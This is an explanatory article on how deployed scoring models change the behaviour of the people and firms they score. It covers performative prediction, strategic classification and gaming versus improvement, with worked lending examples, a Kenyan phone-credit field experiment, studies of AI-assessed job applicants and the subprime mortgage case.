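# How deployed AI models change the incentives of the people and firms they score

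## Models that score people who can respond

A scoring model is a statistical model that uses recorded facts about a person or firm to calculate a number, which somebody then uses to decide how to treat them. Banks use such models to set loan terms, and online platforms use them to choose which sellers and videos to show. The people who build them usually assume that future cases will resemble past records. That assumption is safe enough for weather forecasts, since the atmosphere does not react to them, but borrowers and sellers can find out what raises their scores and change their behaviour to suit. Acting on a score also changes the circumstances of the person or firm scored. A model in use can therefore alter the facts its builders meant it to predict. Economists have argued about this since the 1920s, but it became a subject in its own right in machine learning only in the past decade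 or so.

### A lender's model

The standard example is a bank that automates its lending. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced it in a few lines, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explained it in more detail. The bank has records of past customers that show whether each one defaulted (failed to repay), along with features such as income, card balance and late payments. Features are the recorded facts that a model uses as input. The bank fits a model to these records by running a program that searches for the formula that would have predicted the past defaults with the least error. Given a new applicant's features, the formula returns a score between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability of default. The bank lends to everyone who scores below a chosen cutoff, say 0.10.

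The formula becomes a deployed model, and starts to affect people, when the bank uses its outputs to grant or refuse real loans. The bank is then the model owner, the person or organisation that deploys a model and acts on its outputs. Each applicant is a scored actor, a person, firm or software agent whose treatment depends on what the model outputs about them.

Suppose an applicant scores 0.12, just too high to be approved for a loan worth $600 to her. She could lower her score to 0.09 and get the loan by moving her card debt to a relative's card for a month, which would cost $100 in fees. An actor's payoff is what it gains from an outcome minus what it spent to get it, so moving the debt has a payoff of $500 and doing nothing has a payoff of zero. Moving the debt is her best response, the choice with the highest payoff given the model and what others do. If moving it cost $700, her best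 response would be to do nothing.

Her chance of repaying has not changed, because she owes as much as before. This is gaming, which means changing a feature without changing the quality the model is meant to predict. If she had spent the year paying off the debt and become a safer borrower as a result, the same fall in her card balance would have been improvement, which means a change in the feature caused by a change in the underlying quality. Gaming need not involve lying. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a student's success, so a school might want to select on it, but books are cheap, and parents who knew of the rule could buy many that nobody in the home reads.

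A year later, the bank finds that customers with low card balances have defaulted more often than the model predicted. The usual remedy is retraining, or fitting the model again on data gathered since the last version went into use. The new formula gives card balance less weight, so applicants look for another feature to adjust, and the bank retrains again. This may go on indefinitely, or it may settle into an equilibrium, a state in which no actor gains by changing its choice alone. Applicants would then have no further change worth making, and the bank would get the same formula if it retrained. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model. They call the model with the lowest error, once its own effect on the data is counted, performatively optimal, and this may be a different model.

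### Three routes by which a prediction changes what it predicts

A model's owner can change the outcome by acting on the score. Many lenders charge risky applicants more instead of turning them away. Suppose a model correctly puts an applicant's risk of default at 12 percent for a loan at the ordinary rate. The lender then charges her a much higher rate, and the larger monthly payment raises her risk to 18 percent. The forecast is now too low because of the lender's decision, not because of any strategic behavior by the applicant. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender could predict default separately for each interest rate it might charge.

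Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong by preventing the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One flags patients likely to be readmitted soon after discharge. The hospital gives them extra follow-up care, and some stay well as a result. The other model estimates the chance of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted.

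The people and firms being scored can also change their own features, as the applicant with the card debt did. Kehrenberg and colleagues think this is harder to fix than the interest-rate problem. A bank can add the rate it charged to its records, but it usually cannot tell whether an applicant reached a given card balance through a year of saving or with a relative's help. People also sometimes want the score that sounds worse. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a patient who knows that "high-risk" cases receive extra care has a reason to exaggerate symptoms in the discharge interview.

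The remaining route is a change in who appears in the data. Applicants who expect a refusal stop applying, while others start applying because they hear that the bank is generous to people like them. The bank also distorts the data, since it only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. Fybish and Susnjak, drawing on a classification of feedback loops by Pagan and colleagues, describe how a group's share of the training data can shrink with each round of retraining until the group disappears from it. This can happen without any individual changing. It is also the hardest of these errors for a model's owner to notice, because if the model wrongly rejects a class of reliable borrowers, the bank will never get the repayment records that would reveal the mistake.

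All these effects can occur at once, and the bank sees only their combined result. If the model forecast a default rate of 10 percent and the actual rate is 14, the cause might be the high interest rates, gaming, a riskier pool of applicants, or a recession unrelated to the model. Machine-learning researchers call any such change in the data over time distribution shift or concept drift, whatever its cause. Banks routinely respond by retraining the model, but different causes call for different fixes. If applicants are gaming the model, the bank needs to verify card balances or stop using them. If the problem is that the bank never sees how rejected applicants would have behaved, it could lend to a few of them to find out.

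### The parties and what they want

The interests of a bank and its applicants partly overlap. Early research on spam filters and intrusion detection used models in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but Hardt and colleagues object that this rarely fits decisions about people, since both sides benefit when a good student gets into a good college. Both sides also benefit when a bank lends to a reliable borrower. The bank wants accurate scores because they help it make profitable decisions, while applicants want credit on good terms whether or not their scores are accurate. Reliable applicants still benefit from a model that can tell them from unreliable ones, because if gaming increases defaults, the bank is likely to raise rates for everybody.

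Applicants may be rivals without knowing it. The rivalry is clearer where places are limited, as in university admissions or on the first page of search results, and one person's higher score pushes someone else down. Model owners also have rivals. When one bank rejects borrowers, they apply to another, which changes the pool that the second bank's model scores. A borrower who has learned to lower a card balance for one lender also does so for others.

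Sellers of advice and researchers also earn their living from knowledge about models. Sellers of advice, such as credit-repair firms, admissions coaches and consultants on search rankings, do best when a model is predictable enough for them to learn how it scores but obscure enough that customers cannot learn this on their own. Researchers want findings they can publish, and once these are published, anyone can use them without helping to pay for the research, which economists call free riding.

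Owners often respond by keeping the model's workings secret from the people and firms it scores. Hardt and colleagues cite credit scoring as a field where fear of gaming is a reason for secrecy. They doubt that the secrecy lasts long, because details leak, outsiders can infer a good deal by watching who gets accepted, and the law sometimes requires disclosure.

### Forecasts that stay true after publication

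The worry that predictions can change the outcomes they predict is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title as the paper by Perdomo and colleagues, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that would change the outcome and so make the forecast wrong.

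The reply came in 1954 from Grunberg and Modigliani, who wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and from Herbert Simon, who wrote about election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect the outcome because the forecaster keeps them secret, from public ones, which people read and react to. They asked whether a public prediction could still come true.

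A published forecast can change the result it predicts and still be correct. Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe, so she loses one point for every five points by which the forecast puts her above 50. If the pollster publishes 60, she gets 58. If the pollster allows for this and publishes 58, fewer supporters stay at home and she gets 58.4. But if the pollster publishes 58⅓, she gets exactly 58⅓.

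Even when publishing a forecast changes the outcome, at least one possible forecast will come true if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds to the forecast continuously, without jumps. A square graph shows why, with the published forecast along the bottom and the outcome it causes up the side, both from 0 to 1. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal, and the forecast at that point comes true. If the outcome jumps, there may be no such forecast. For example, if every driver takes a road when the forecast puts it at less than half full, and none takes it otherwise, every possible forecast for that road is wrong.

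The proof refutes Morgenstern's claim that correct public forecasts are impossible, but it is much less help to a working forecaster. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that finding the right number requires knowing the whole pattern of reactions, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct prediction might exist without anyone ever discovering it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist at all unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

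### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

In the 1970s, three authors approached this problem through policy. Writers on machine learning still use their names, often interchangeably, though the three made different claims.

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. It comes from *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper on the problems that followed the British authorities' 1971 change in monetary policy. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later generalisation. The law does not predict what happens to the activity underlying the regularity.

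In a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what is now called Campbell's law: the more a number counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his cases is the police "clearance rate", the share of crimes solved. Departments under pressure to raise it left complaints unrecorded, which corrupted the statistic. Worse, the pressure distorted criminal justice itself, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

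According to the Lucas critique, relationships estimated under one policy cannot show what another policy would do. The problem arises even without corruption, because people's sensible choices depend on the policy they live under. The economist Robert Lucas used inflation as one example in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). In his model, sellers produce more when prices are higher than they expected. As long as average inflation holds steady, recorded output rises with inflation, and a government might conclude that it can permanently raise output by permanently raising inflation. Once it tries, sellers come to expect the higher inflation and output returns to its usual path.

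For the bank, Goodhart's law means that card balances stop predicting default. Campbell's means that borrowers also waste money shuffling debt around. Lucas's argument applies before either has happened. The bank cannot tell from its old records how people would behave under a new cutoff. Lucas was also the most hopeful of the three. He thought that short-term forecasts seldom suffered from the problem, and that responses to a new policy might be predictable if the policy was a fixed rule that everyone understood. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must "take the latter into their confidence". Lenders who keep their models secret do the opposite in response to much the same problem.

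### From economics to machine learning

Machine learning theorists took up very little of this and kept treating the source of their data as fixed. A paper by Hardt and colleagues, a preprint in 2015 and published in 2016, introduced strategic classification, the theory of classifiers whose subjects can spend money or effort to change their features and get a better result. In its two-move game, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting and rejecting, and then a player called Contestant, who knows the rule, decides whether changing features is worth it. Jury is scored on how well the final decisions match Contestant's correct classification before the change. Every change of features therefore counts as gaming, and the original game cannot represent an applicant who really becomes a better borrower.

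Performative prediction followed in 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues released the first version of their paper. The term covers any prediction in which deploying the model changes the data it is meant to predict. Instead of a game, they used a "distribution map", which assigns to each model the owner might deploy the data that would result. The map doesn't specify why the data change, so it can represent the effects of the bank's interest rates as well as changes in the borrower's card balance, and strategic classification becomes a special case. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that this breadth makes performative prediction more than a new name for Goodhart's law. For example, drivers who follow a navigation app onto a quiet road and jam it change the data without manipulating anything.

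This generality has drawbacks. A model's owner seldom knows the map, and in its basic form the map has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data, whether applicants have had a week to study it or ten years. In 1954, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon considered one forecast of one total, whereas a lender's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, and both the applicant's features and the eventual outcome can change in response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point to another difference, which matters a good deal for retraining. The economists assumed that an unpublished forecast could be exactly right. A model with a limited formula usually cannot be right about everyone even when nobody reacts to it, so a model that retraining leaves unchanged may still be worse than one the lender has never tried.

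## How a score changes what the scored person chooses

Strategic classification starts from the choice that the applicant with the card debt faced: whether a better result is worth the cost of changing her features. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, write her choice as a short formula. A person with features x moves to whatever features x′ give the largest value of

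f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from x to x′, measured so that approval is worth 1. People stay at x if the bank would approve them there, or if getting approved would cost them more than 1.

The bank moves first and picks the rule that will be most accurate once applicants have responded to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits openly and the other responds.

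### The price of a higher cutoff

Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at least 60, with higher scores indicating safer borrowers. Approval is worth 10 to every applicant, and each extra point costs 1. An applicant at 52 spends 8 to reach the cutoff and ends up 2 ahead. An applicant at 49 would have to spend 11, so she does nothing. Everyone who starts at 50 or above is therefore approved, assuming that an applicant at exactly 50, who breaks even, also raises her score. If only people who started at 60 or above are good risks, the bank now lends by mistake to everyone who started between 50 and 60.

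The bank can restore accuracy by raising the cutoff to 70. An applicant truly at 60 will pay 10 to get there, and one at 59 won't pay 11, so the bank again approves only the good risks. But a good applicant at 63, who used to qualify without paying to raise her score, now has to pay 7. Nobody has a reason to go past 70, so everyone who started between 60 and 70 ends up at exactly 70, and a bank that wants to charge the safest of them less can't tell who they are.

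The table compares three cutoffs when there is one applicant at every whole-number score.

| Cutoff | Bad risks approved | Bad risks' spending | Good risks' spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Applicants spend 55 in total whatever cutoff the bank sets, but a higher cutoff shifts that spending from people who shouldn't get a loan to people who should. Each gain in accuracy also costs good applicants more than the last. The first five points keep out five bad risks and cost good applicants 15, while the next five keep out another five and cost them 40 more.

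Milli and colleagues proved that the conflict arises whatever the numbers, provided that features indicating a better chance of repaying always cost more to reach and that looking worse costs nothing. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that good applicants would have to bear to win approval, whether or not they choose to bear it. Under these assumptions, an applicant who wants approval aims for the least costly features that the bank will accept, so any rule works like a cutoff on the probability of repaying. If nobody responded to the rule, the most accurate cutoff would be one half. When applicants do respond, a cutoff below one half can only let in more people who will probably default, so a bank seeking more accuracy has to raise the cutoff. A higher cutoff never lowers the cost of approval for a good applicant, and it raises the cost for some. Any rule that is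 more accurate than the one-half cutoff therefore imposes a larger social burden.

Past a certain cutoff, accuracy also falls, so nobody gains from raising it further. Earlier research had recommended the most accurate cutoff, which also places the heaviest burden on applicants of all the cutoffs worth considering. Milli and colleagues argue that model owners should often choose a lower one, for instance when a feature is burdensome for applicants to supply and adds little accuracy. They point out that applicants do bear such burdens in American lending, where even creditworthy people open extra credit lines just to raise their scores.

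Their measure leaves out the lower charges that good applicants may get if fewer borrowers default. If the reduction were worth 6 to each borrower, the applicant at 66, who pays 4 to reach the cutoff, would be better off, while the applicant at 62, who pays 8, would be worse off. The theorem covers only the cost of reaching the cutoff, so it doesn't show whether the people who pay it are worse off overall.

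### When the same point costs some people more

The cutoff of 70 worked perfectly because every applicant faced the same costs. Suppose instead that group A still pays 1 a point but group B pays 2, perhaps because its members have less spare cash or no relative with an unused credit card. Approval is still worth 10, so nobody in group B will pay to raise their score by more than five points. A good applicant from group B whose true score is 62 would have to pay 16 to reach 70, so she doesn't try, and the bank turns away a reliable borrower.

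For good applicants between 60 and 69, the average cost of reaching 70 is 5.5 in group A and 11 in group B. At a cutoff of 65, the averages would be 1.5 and 3. Raising the cutoff from 65 to 70 therefore widens the gap between the groups from 1.5 to 5.5. Milli and colleagues proved that this happens under two definitions of disadvantage, and that the gap grows as the owner's accuracy improves.

The groups also suffer different kinds of error. With a cutoff of 67, bad risks in group A whose true scores are 57, 58 and 59 can still buy a passing score, while good risks in group B at 60 and 61 cannot. Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan found this pattern in 2019. In their model, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) recounts, the owner's best rule wrongly refuses only members of the disadvantaged group and wrongly approves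 only members of the advantaged one. If the example has one applicant from each group at every score, every cutoff from 65 to 70 produces five mistakes, the fewest possible with a single cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 65 to 70 changes those mistakes from five bad loans to group A into five refusals of good borrowers from group B, so a bank that fears defaults more than lost customers will choose 70.

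Requiring similar approval rates for both groups may not help. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that earlier researchers named fairness reversal. The owner adjusts its rule to favour the disadvantaged group, members of the advantaged group learn of the adjustment and exploit it, and the gap in approvals ends up wider than it would have been without the adjustment.

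### Gaming, improvement and causal knowledge

All of this assumes that the applicant's true quality is fixed, but whether a high cutoff does harm depends on what people do to meet it. If the applicants between 60 and 70 reach it by moving debts around, the 55 they spend is wasted. If they pay debts off instead, the same 55 makes them safer customers for the bank, and an applicant who climbs from 58 to 70 that way may deserve her loan.

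John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in 2020 that nobody can tell gaming from improvement without knowing what causes what. Suppose a bank's records show that customers with low card balances seldom default. A high balance might cause default because interest uses up money needed for other payments. Or careful people might both keep low balances and repay their loans, while the balance itself has no effect. Both explanations fit the records, and a model fitted to those records would give card balance the same weight in either case. But paying off her card makes an applicant a safer borrower only if the first explanation is true. If the second is true, it just makes her look safer. Miller, Milli and Hardt proved that designing rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as causal inference, because anyone with a general method for designing such rules could use it to work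 out causes and effects.

A bank could run an experiment to find out whether card debt causes default. For example, it could pay off part of the debt of some customers chosen at random and check whether they default less than the rest. Even if debt does cause default, the bank would have to watch for borrowers who lower the recorded balance without reducing their actual debt.

One response to gaming is to use only features that cause the outcome, so that working for a better score does people some good, as when students learn a subject because there is an exam. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, regard this as an extreme form of economists' common practice of restricting a model to features they have theoretical reasons to trust. They object that it treats every feature as either impossible to manipulate or worthless, when most can be shifted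 with some effort or money and still carry information. Gaming can even make a model more accurate. If the applicants who can move a debt to a relative are also the ones whose family would help with a missed payment, then the ability to move a debt is a sign of a safer borrower.

Knowing the causes is not enough to make people choose the honest route, since a trick may raise the score more for the same effort. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in work first circulated in 2018, asked when an evaluator who sees only results can get people to put in real effort. For example, a student might be graded on a test and homework. An hour of study adds 3 marks to the test and 2 to the homework. An hour spent preparing to cheat adds 4 to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 4 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, the student gains more marks by cheating than by studying. If both marks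 count equally, an hour of study adds 5 in total and an hour of either trick adds 4, so the student studies.

If copying becomes easier, so that an hour of it adds 10 marks, the student can match an hour's study with 45 minutes of cheating and 12 minutes of copying, with three minutes to spare. No weighting of the two marks will then make study the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan show more generally that an evaluator can induce a given kind of effort only if no other mix of activities produces results at least as good with less effort. When that condition holds, a weighted sum of the results is enough to induce it. This gives a bank a reason to score several features that honest effort improves together. Paying off a card lowers the balance and may also reduce late payments, whereas borrowing a relative's card only lowers the balance.

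### A test with phone users in Kenya

Applying the theory requires knowing how hard it is for people to change each feature, which few model owners have measured. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured it in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The experiment imitated "digital credit", small loans that lenders grant based on how applicants use their phones. At the time, about 27 percent of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. Gaming was already a known problem for these lenders. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had spent months working out one lender's model with 30 SIM cards, taken $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

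Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to a model's predictions instead. Participants installed an app that ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features, such as calls, texts, battery use and the apps they opened. Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a new "challenge", and the researchers paid the winnings by mobile money a week later. Average weekly payouts were close to the size of a typical digital loan, about $4.80.

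In control weeks, everyone received a flat payment, so the researchers could see how people used their phones when their pay didn't depend on it. In other weeks, participants received simple challenges that paid them for one behaviour, for instance 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assigned the behaviour and the amount at random to measure how much people changed each behaviour for a given reward. In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classed them as, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomised whether an ordinary or a "manipulation-robust" rule determined the payment, and whether the participant could see the rule.

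To turn these responses into costs, the researchers assumed that each further step away from normal behaviour costs more than the one before. If shifting a behaviour by d actions costs ½kd², then someone who earns r for each action shifts by r/k. They estimated k at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so a reward of one cent per action would lead a typical participant to send about 29 extra texts a week but make only two extra calls. Receiving calls was harder to change than making them, because it depends on other people. The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) lists the costs of all the rewarded behaviours. The highest is for the share of time spent near the study's office, and it is high enough to imply no measurable response.

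People also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to shift behaviour as someone at the 10th. These differences do more damage than the gaming itself because, as the cutoff example showed, an owner can allow for a shift that everybody makes equally but can't undo one whose size varies from person to person. People varied most on the features that were easiest to change on average.

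For the ordinary rules, the researchers used LASSO, a standard method that fits a weighted sum of features and drops the weaker ones. LASSO assumes people will keep behaving as they did in the control weeks. The robust method looks for the weights that will predict best after each person has responded to them. The two rules for spotting high earners are below, with payments in US cents per action.

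| Behaviour | Cost (k) | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | not used |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | not used | −0.121 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are hard to fake, and cuts the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters. A rule of thumb such as "leave out anything people can manipulate" would have dropped texts entirely.

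The researchers then compared what each rule paid people with what it should have paid them, given their true characteristics. The next table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars across all the characteristics they tried to predict.

| Condition | Ordinary rules | Robust rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control weeks, no reward for changing | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
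| Reward, rule shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary rules raised the error by 23 percent. When participants could see the rules, the robust ones had 11 percent less error than the ordinary ones (p = 0.021), but they were slightly less accurate in the control weeks.

The result is encouraging, but it rests on weak models. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, and for income alone the robust rule's advantage of 19 cents could easily have been due to chance. Some of the other targets, such as the number of texts a participant had sent in an earlier week, were very close to the behaviours the rules rewarded, which probably made the ordinary rules unusually easy to game. Measuring the costs also took months of paid experiments. Asking people to guess them would be cheaper but not very reliable. The correlation between surveyed guesses and measured costs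 was 0.75 in the 2020 version of the paper and 0.30 in the 2025 version.

The experiment also tested whether people know the rule and respond to it rationally. When participants could see the rule, about 75 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded. When they could not, only 38.5 percent did, and 61 percent went the opposite way. Participants who wanted the app to class them as high earners, but had to guess how, tended to send more texts and make fewer calls, although the rule rewarded fewer texts and more calls. Estimates for single behaviours were imprecise, but the contrast between the two conditions suggests that people do not simply work out how a model scores them.

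Those who saw the rule also had help using it. According to the appendix by Björkegren and colleagues, focus groups had shown that people struggled with decimals, so the app stated the formula in plain words with rounded amounts, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls. It also provided sliders that calculated the payment for any combination of calls and texts. Banks do not offer applicants such tools. Even with this help, participants gamed the ordinary rules less than the researchers' model of behaviour predicted. The model forecast an error of $7.78 for those rules once people could see them, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rules, it forecast $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Best response therefore seems to predict the direction in which informed people move fairly well, but to overstate how far they go when a rule is easy to exploit.

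### Applicants who guess what AI values

Most job applicants never see the scoring rule, and they may not know a model is involved. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) studied what people do when they learn only that an AI will assess them. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI assessor than to a human one. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

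In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. The researchers told half that an AI would assess them and half that a person would, without describing the task or the criteria. On a seven-point scale, those assigned the AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Participants also expected an AI to give more weight to analytical qualities than a human would (5.79 against 4.19).

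A further study asked some people to describe themselves with no assessment, as a baseline. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Applicants therefore adjust their self-presentation for anyone who judges them, but they adjusted it more than twice as far for the AI. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 percent of participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. The employer and the threshold are hypothetical, however, and some people would cross any threshold by chance, since few answer a questionnaire identically on two different days.

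Self-ratings on an imaginary application have no consequences, so the researchers also ran studies with something at stake. They asked 1,789 online workers to rank eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, and told them truthfully that the ranking would decide who joined a pool of paid research participants. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 and 26, with lower totals meaning that workers ranked those attributes higher. The median total was 16 for workers an algorithm would assess and 18 for workers a person would assess. Two later experiments tested whether beliefs about AI caused the difference. Before ranking, some participants wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, or why it might be able to judge emotion and intuition. The effect then vanished in one experiment and reversed in the other.

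Evidence from real hiring is weaker. The researchers advertised two identical freelance jobs for an event planner, one with applicants assessed by AI and one with applicants assessed by humans, and the 278 applicants showed the same tendency (4.41 against 4.02). However, the researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and the result only just reached statistical significance. They also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based tests. The company had not said who or what assessed them, but most suspected an algorithm, and those with stronger suspicions reported adapting their behaviour slightly more (a correlation of 0.12).

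The measured shifts are small, about two places in a ranking total that can vary by 16. *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), the University of St.Gallen's summary of the research for the public, quotes de Bellis making a much stronger claim, that "our humanity is lost" when people become what they think AI wants. Small shifts can still matter to an employer, because they can change the results of people near the threshold.

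Trying to appear analytical was rational for these participants, given their belief that the AI favoured analytical people. When the researchers weakened that belief, the behaviour weakened too. But nobody had told the participants what the AI valued, and their guess may have been wrong. In a sample of 1,166 people representative of the United States, the tendency to appear analytical was no weaker among those who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge or used AI more often. Age was the only trait that clearly mattered, with a stronger effect among younger people.

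### Best responses to a rule that people have wrong

Both experiments suggest changing the formula so that the applicant maximises the decision she expects, given what she believes about the rule, minus the cost of changing her behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues include such a version. In their setting, where payment rises steadily with each action, uncertainty alone does not alter the average response as long as beliefs are right on average and people don't mind risk. If they dislike risk, uncertainty makes them respond less. But beliefs in these experiments were not spread evenly around the truth. Participants in Kenya who could not see the rule more often changed their behaviour in the direction it penalised, and most of the job candidates held the same belief about what AI scores highly.

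Being wrong about the cutoff can hurt applicants in two ways. When the cutoff is 70, a good applicant at 62 who thinks it is 65 pays 3 to reach 65, and the bank still refuses her. If she thinks it is 80, she stays at 62, although she could have paid 8 for an approval worth 10.

The bank loses too, because it raised the cutoff expecting good applicants to raise their scores to meet it. If none of them do, a cutoff of 70 turns away every good applicant who scores between 60 and 69, and the bank would have done better to leave the cutoff at 60. Correcting for gaming that never happens thus creates new errors. The robust Kenyan rules did not have this problem, since they did no worse than the ordinary ones when participants had to guess. They also adjusted the weights on several features, which is a milder correction than moving a single cutoff by ten points.

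People might learn the rule from experience. Lv and colleagues model applicants who know that a bank uses one of several fairness rules but not which one. Each applicant starts by thinking all the rules equally likely, chooses the best response to that mixture, and revises the probabilities after every decision. They prove that these beliefs converge on the true rule, and that applicants who know nothing about the rule spend more on changing their features than those who know it. Their experiments use simulated applicants who update their beliefs by the laws of probability, so they show what ideal learners would do, not whether people learn this way. The simulated applicants also get many attempts at a rule that stays the same, whereas a person might apply for a mortgage only twice in her life, and the bank may have changed its model in between.

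## Why data predict less well once a model relies on them

A model can lose accuracy even when nobody games it. A bank's records cover only some of the things that determine whether a borrower repays. Borrowers who know which of these things the model uses have a reason to work on them and neglect the rest. A given credit score or card balance may then belong to a different kind of borrower than it did when the bank fitted the model.

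An applicant has $3,000 in savings and $3,000 of card debt, and her bank scores the card balance but has no record of her savings. She uses all her savings to pay off the card. This really eliminates the debt, unlike moving it to a relative's card, but it leaves her with nothing to fall back on if she misses a month's pay. If people with low balances in the bank's old data usually had savings as well, those savings were part of the reason they seldom defaulted. In that case, she is more likely to default than they were, even though her balance is now as low as theirs.

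### One score, different borrowers

Lenders can cause the same shift even if no borrower changes. Suppose 1,000 people with a credit score of 620 apply for mortgages. 800 have secure jobs, and 5 percent of them would default. The other 200 are likely to lose their jobs soon, and 40 percent of them would default. The score contains nothing about job security, but a loan officer can learn about it by asking questions and calling the employer. At first the officers check everyone and refuse the 200. Later they check only half of the applicants, and eventually they check none.

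| Applicants questioned | Loans to people with secure jobs | Loans to people with insecure jobs | Defaults | Default rate at a score of 620 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 800 | 0 | 40 | 5.0% |
| Half | 800 | 100 | 80 | 8.9% |
| None | 800 | 200 | 120 | 12.0% |

If q is the share of approved borrowers with insecure jobs, the default rate at this score is

0.05(1 − q) + 0.40q

The two groups of borrowers still default at rates of 5 and 40 percent, and every borrower still scores 620. But q, the second group's share of borrowers, rises from 0 to 0.2, which raises the overall default rate from 5 to 12 percent. A model fitted while the officers were questioning everyone will still predict 5 percent. Because q isn't in its records, the bank learns of the change only when the loans go bad.

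A model can use only recorded information. Economists call information "hard" if it can be recorded and means the same thing to everyone who reads it, as a credit score does. They call information such as job security "soft", meaning that an outsider cannot easily verify it.

### Subprime mortgages, 1997 to 2006

The best-known record of this kind comes from American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with a poor credit history. The share of these loans that lenders sold to investors, who packaged them into securities (a practice called securitisation), rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that these sales removed the lenders' reason to collect soft information. *Subprime mortgage crisis*, the University of Michigan's summary of the research for the public, gives examples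 of what lenders stopped finding out, such as how secure a borrower's job was and whether she had large expenses coming up.

Suppose that questioning all 1,000 applicants costs the lender $500,000, and that refusing the 200 with insecure jobs saves whoever holds the loans $2 million. A lender that keeps all its loans gains $1.5 million by asking. If investors buy 80 percent of the loans, picked at random, the lender keeps only $400,000 of the saving and loses $100,000 by asking. It can't recover the difference through a higher price, because investors can't check whether it asked. In this example the lender stops asking once it sells more than 75 percent of its loans. Rajan and colleagues proved that such a threshold exists in a more general model. Investors in that model assume that nobody has screened the borrowers and pay accordingly, but a statistical model fitted to loans from before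 the change gives wrong forecasts.

To test the theory, Rajan and colleagues first examined interest rates, using a database covering more than 90 percent of securitised subprime loans. A lender that knows more about a borrower than her file contains will sometimes charge her more or less than her score suggests. If lenders were relying less on such soft information, rates should have followed the recorded facts more closely. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a percentage of the home's value) explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50 percent by 2006. Rates for people with the same score also became more alike, and this happened faster at low scores, where a lender has most to learn from soft information.

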